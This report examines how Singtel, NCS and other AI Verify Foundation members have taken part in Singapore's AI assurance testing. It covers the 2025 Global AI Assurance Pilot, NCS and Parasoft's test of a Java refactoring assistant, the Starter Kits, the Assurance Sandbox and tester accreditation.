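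These statements show that a company joined and, occasionally, what it planned to do, but they do not reliably indicate what it did next. NCS has more documented testing work than any other telecom-related member, but its statement is largely about cybersecurity and mentions none of its tests. A vague statement from Telenor or Twilio therefore does not prove that the company has done nothing.

### Members that report testing

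Singapore Airlines calls itself an early user of AI Verify and says the framework helped it strengthen trust in its data. It also published a more detailed account of the trial on its chatbot Joey. Finbots.AI, a Singapore startup, says it was among the first local startups to complete the toolkit.

Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, took part in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a 2025 programme that paired companies with specialist testers. It submitted AskMax, a virtual concierge chatbot, to the testing firms PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI. Guardrails says it used simulated conversations in the pilot to identify which parts of an application worked and which did not. The airport group says the pilot helped it validate its internal processes and find areas for growth.

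Changi Airport Group used two outside testers for AskMax, while Singtel relied on NCS and a laboratory that NCS helps run to test its chatbot, Shirley. Changi Airport Group's statement gives no failure rate, so it does not show that AskMax is more reliable than Shirley.

### How the pilot worked

The Foundation and IMDA announced the pilot in February 2025. Testing took place in March and April, and the organisers presented the results in May. According to the Foundation, 17 organisations that deployed generative AI applications worked with 16 testing firms, and each deployer had one or two testers. Some deployers chose their own testers, and the Foundation matched others with testers. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places.

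The ground rules required each application to use at least one language model or multimodal model, which also handles material such as images or sound. The application had to be in use or intended for use, so a proof of concept did not qualify. Testers had to examine the whole application rather than just the underlying model, and run technical tests rather than review the company's paperwork. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application.

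Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven were in beta or open only to a limited group. Most served specialists inside an organisation, and five served customers or citizens. People reviewed or acted on the output as part of the workflow in 12 of the 17. The pilot therefore offers less evidence about applications that deal with customers without human involvement, such as an automated telecom helpline.

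One lesson was that errors matter more in some settings than others. The AI Verify Foundation points out that a hospital can tolerate fewer mistakes in a clinical application than a company can in a customer-service chatbot. Connecting a model to existing data and systems also creates more places where something can go wrong. If a telecom chatbot quoted the wrong roaming charge, for example, the model might have misread the tariff, or the company might have supplied an old one, which a test of the model alone would miss.

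According to The Straits Times, the pilot's organisers also concluded that testing cannot do without human experts, who are needed to choose suitable tests, make sense of the results and oversee the steps in between. This affects the cost of testing, because a company cannot simply buy software and accept its scores. The evidence comes from practitioners' experiences with applications that companies volunteered, so it does not establish how often generative AI applications fail in general or how much human review would be enough.

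### Telecom participants in the pilot

NCS, a Singtel subsidiary, took part and was the only named participant with a clear link to the telecom industry. Singtel itself almost certainly did not take part. The participant list names 14 of the 17 deployers and leaves three anonymous. The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* describes those three as a wealth management institution, a multinational insurer and a high-tech manufacturing firm, none of which fits Singtel. The list also names 15 of the 16 testers, none of them a telecom company. The unnamed tester is unlikely to be Singtel, which is not a specialist testing firm.

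NCS submitted an in-house coding assistant, not a telecom application, for assessment. The assistant, Sunshine.Coder, refactors Java code, restructuring existing programs without changing what they are meant to do. Its tester was Parasoft, a software-testing company and fellow General Member. The AI Verify Foundation's *Is AI-Refactored Code Safer and Smarter?* (2025) describes how the two companies tested whether the assistant removed security weaknesses or introduced new ones.

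The companies used code from two systems, an early-stage online shop and a mature batch-processing system. Sunshine.Coder refactored both with a basic language model and a more advanced one. Parasoft's Jtest software then scanned the code without running it, matched problems to a public catalogue of software weaknesses and sorted them into three severity levels. The companies compared the number and severity of problems before and after refactoring. In a further round, they added Jtest's findings to the prompts to tell the assistant what to fix.

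The assistant needed little guidance to improve the mature code, but it needed more detailed prompts for the early-stage code. The more advanced model did better, and feeding Jtest's findings back to the assistant produced more precise fixes, especially for the online shop. NCS and Parasoft describe these results without giving counts of the problems found.

The last result needs some caution because Jtest listed the faults and then checked the corrections, and an assistant given that list should do better on the same tool's check. The improvement shows that the assistant can act on a scanner's warnings, which is useful, but it does not show that the code is free of faults Jtest cannot detect. The scan also never runs the program, so it cannot confirm that the program still works as intended.

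The test took eight weeks, with less than one full-time person from Parasoft and part-time help from four NCS developers. Parasoft's work included advising NCS on how to set up and run the scans, so NCS may have done much of the practical work itself. That makes the test less independent than the pilot's rule about outside testers might suggest.

### What followed the pilot

The pilot led to a set of testing guidelines, a permanent version of the matching scheme and a programme to accredit testing firms. The table lists who can take part in each and which telecom companies or their subsidiaries are known to have done so by late 2026. Foundation membership is not a published condition for taking part in any of the three.

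| Initiative | Who can take part | Known telecom participants |
|---|---|---|
| Starter Kit for LLM applications | Anyone can use it | None known from the consultation |
| Starter Kit for AI agents | Anyone can use it | Singtel, consulted on the content |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Builders and deployers of generative AI applications, and specialist testers | NCS |
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications | None among the first five accredited |

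Anyone could comment by email on IMDA's draft of the first Starter Kit during a four-week public consultation that ended on 25 June 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the draft covered the same four risks that Moonshot's general-availability version tests for. The Foundation now also includes bias in decision-making among the risks that the kit's core benchmarks cover. IMDA drew on the pilot when it wrote the guidelines, so NCS's experience may have influenced them indirectly.

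Singtel's role in the October 2026 kit for agents is better documented, but it was a consultation, not a test. Chee names Singtel, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as examples of the companies consulted, so the full group may include other telecom firms. The kit has four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA also drew on the Sandbox and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's work.

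IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025 to continue the pilot's matching work. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists three entry conditions: an application must use a language or multimodal model, be live or intended for live use, and add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know. Testing lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Shirley appears to meet the first two conditions, but Singtel's model for predicting contract renewals would probably not qualify because it is not a language model.

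The testing firm may charge for its work. IMDA and the Foundation are working on partial funding for deployers, and one criterion will be whether the testing takes place in Singapore. Participants do not have to use the Foundation's own software, so a company may have taken part without using Moonshot.

Participation in the Sandbox does not bring regulatory approval. Regulators may observe a test, but a company can decline their involvement. This option helps a telecom operator less, because IMDA both runs the Sandbox and regulates the industry. An operator might hesitate to reveal faults to the agency that can fine it, although there is no evidence that this kept Singtel away.

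By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. This total probably includes the pilot, since the Foundation lists 17 case studies for 2025 and 13 for 2026. NCS appears in both years, in 2026 for its work with AIQURIS on a career-guidance chatbot. The Foundation names no telecom operator in either year, and the only unnamed deployer in 2026 is a retailer.

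An undated IMDA annex, *List of Participants in Sandbox*, lists Singtel and 15 other organisations. It does not name the sandbox or describe what Singtel tested there. The sandbox is unlikely to be the one launched in 2025, because the list includes Anthropic, Nvidia and Stability AI, which are better known for building models or chips than for deploying customer applications. It is more likely to be IMDA's 2023 Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, which aimed to develop shared ways of evaluating models.

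The government announced the accreditation programme in May 2026, a year after the pilot ended. It is for companies that offer testing as a service, so selling a testing product is not enough. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, applicants must demonstrate technical competence, a relevant track record, sound finances and enough capacity to do the work, and must commit to business activity in Singapore. There is no application or accreditation fee.

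At least four of the first five accredited firms are Foundation members: Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Members may have heard about the programme earlier or had more experience with the Foundation's methods, but the published criteria give them no preference. Accreditation covers specific testing skills, so a company like Singtel would still need to check that a firm is qualified to test its kind of application.

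Singtel is more likely to hire an accredited tester than to become one. NCS is a more plausible applicant because it has developed a testing method and sells technology services. If NCS became accredited, it could test other companies' systems, but it would be less independent when testing Singtel's because Singtel owns it.
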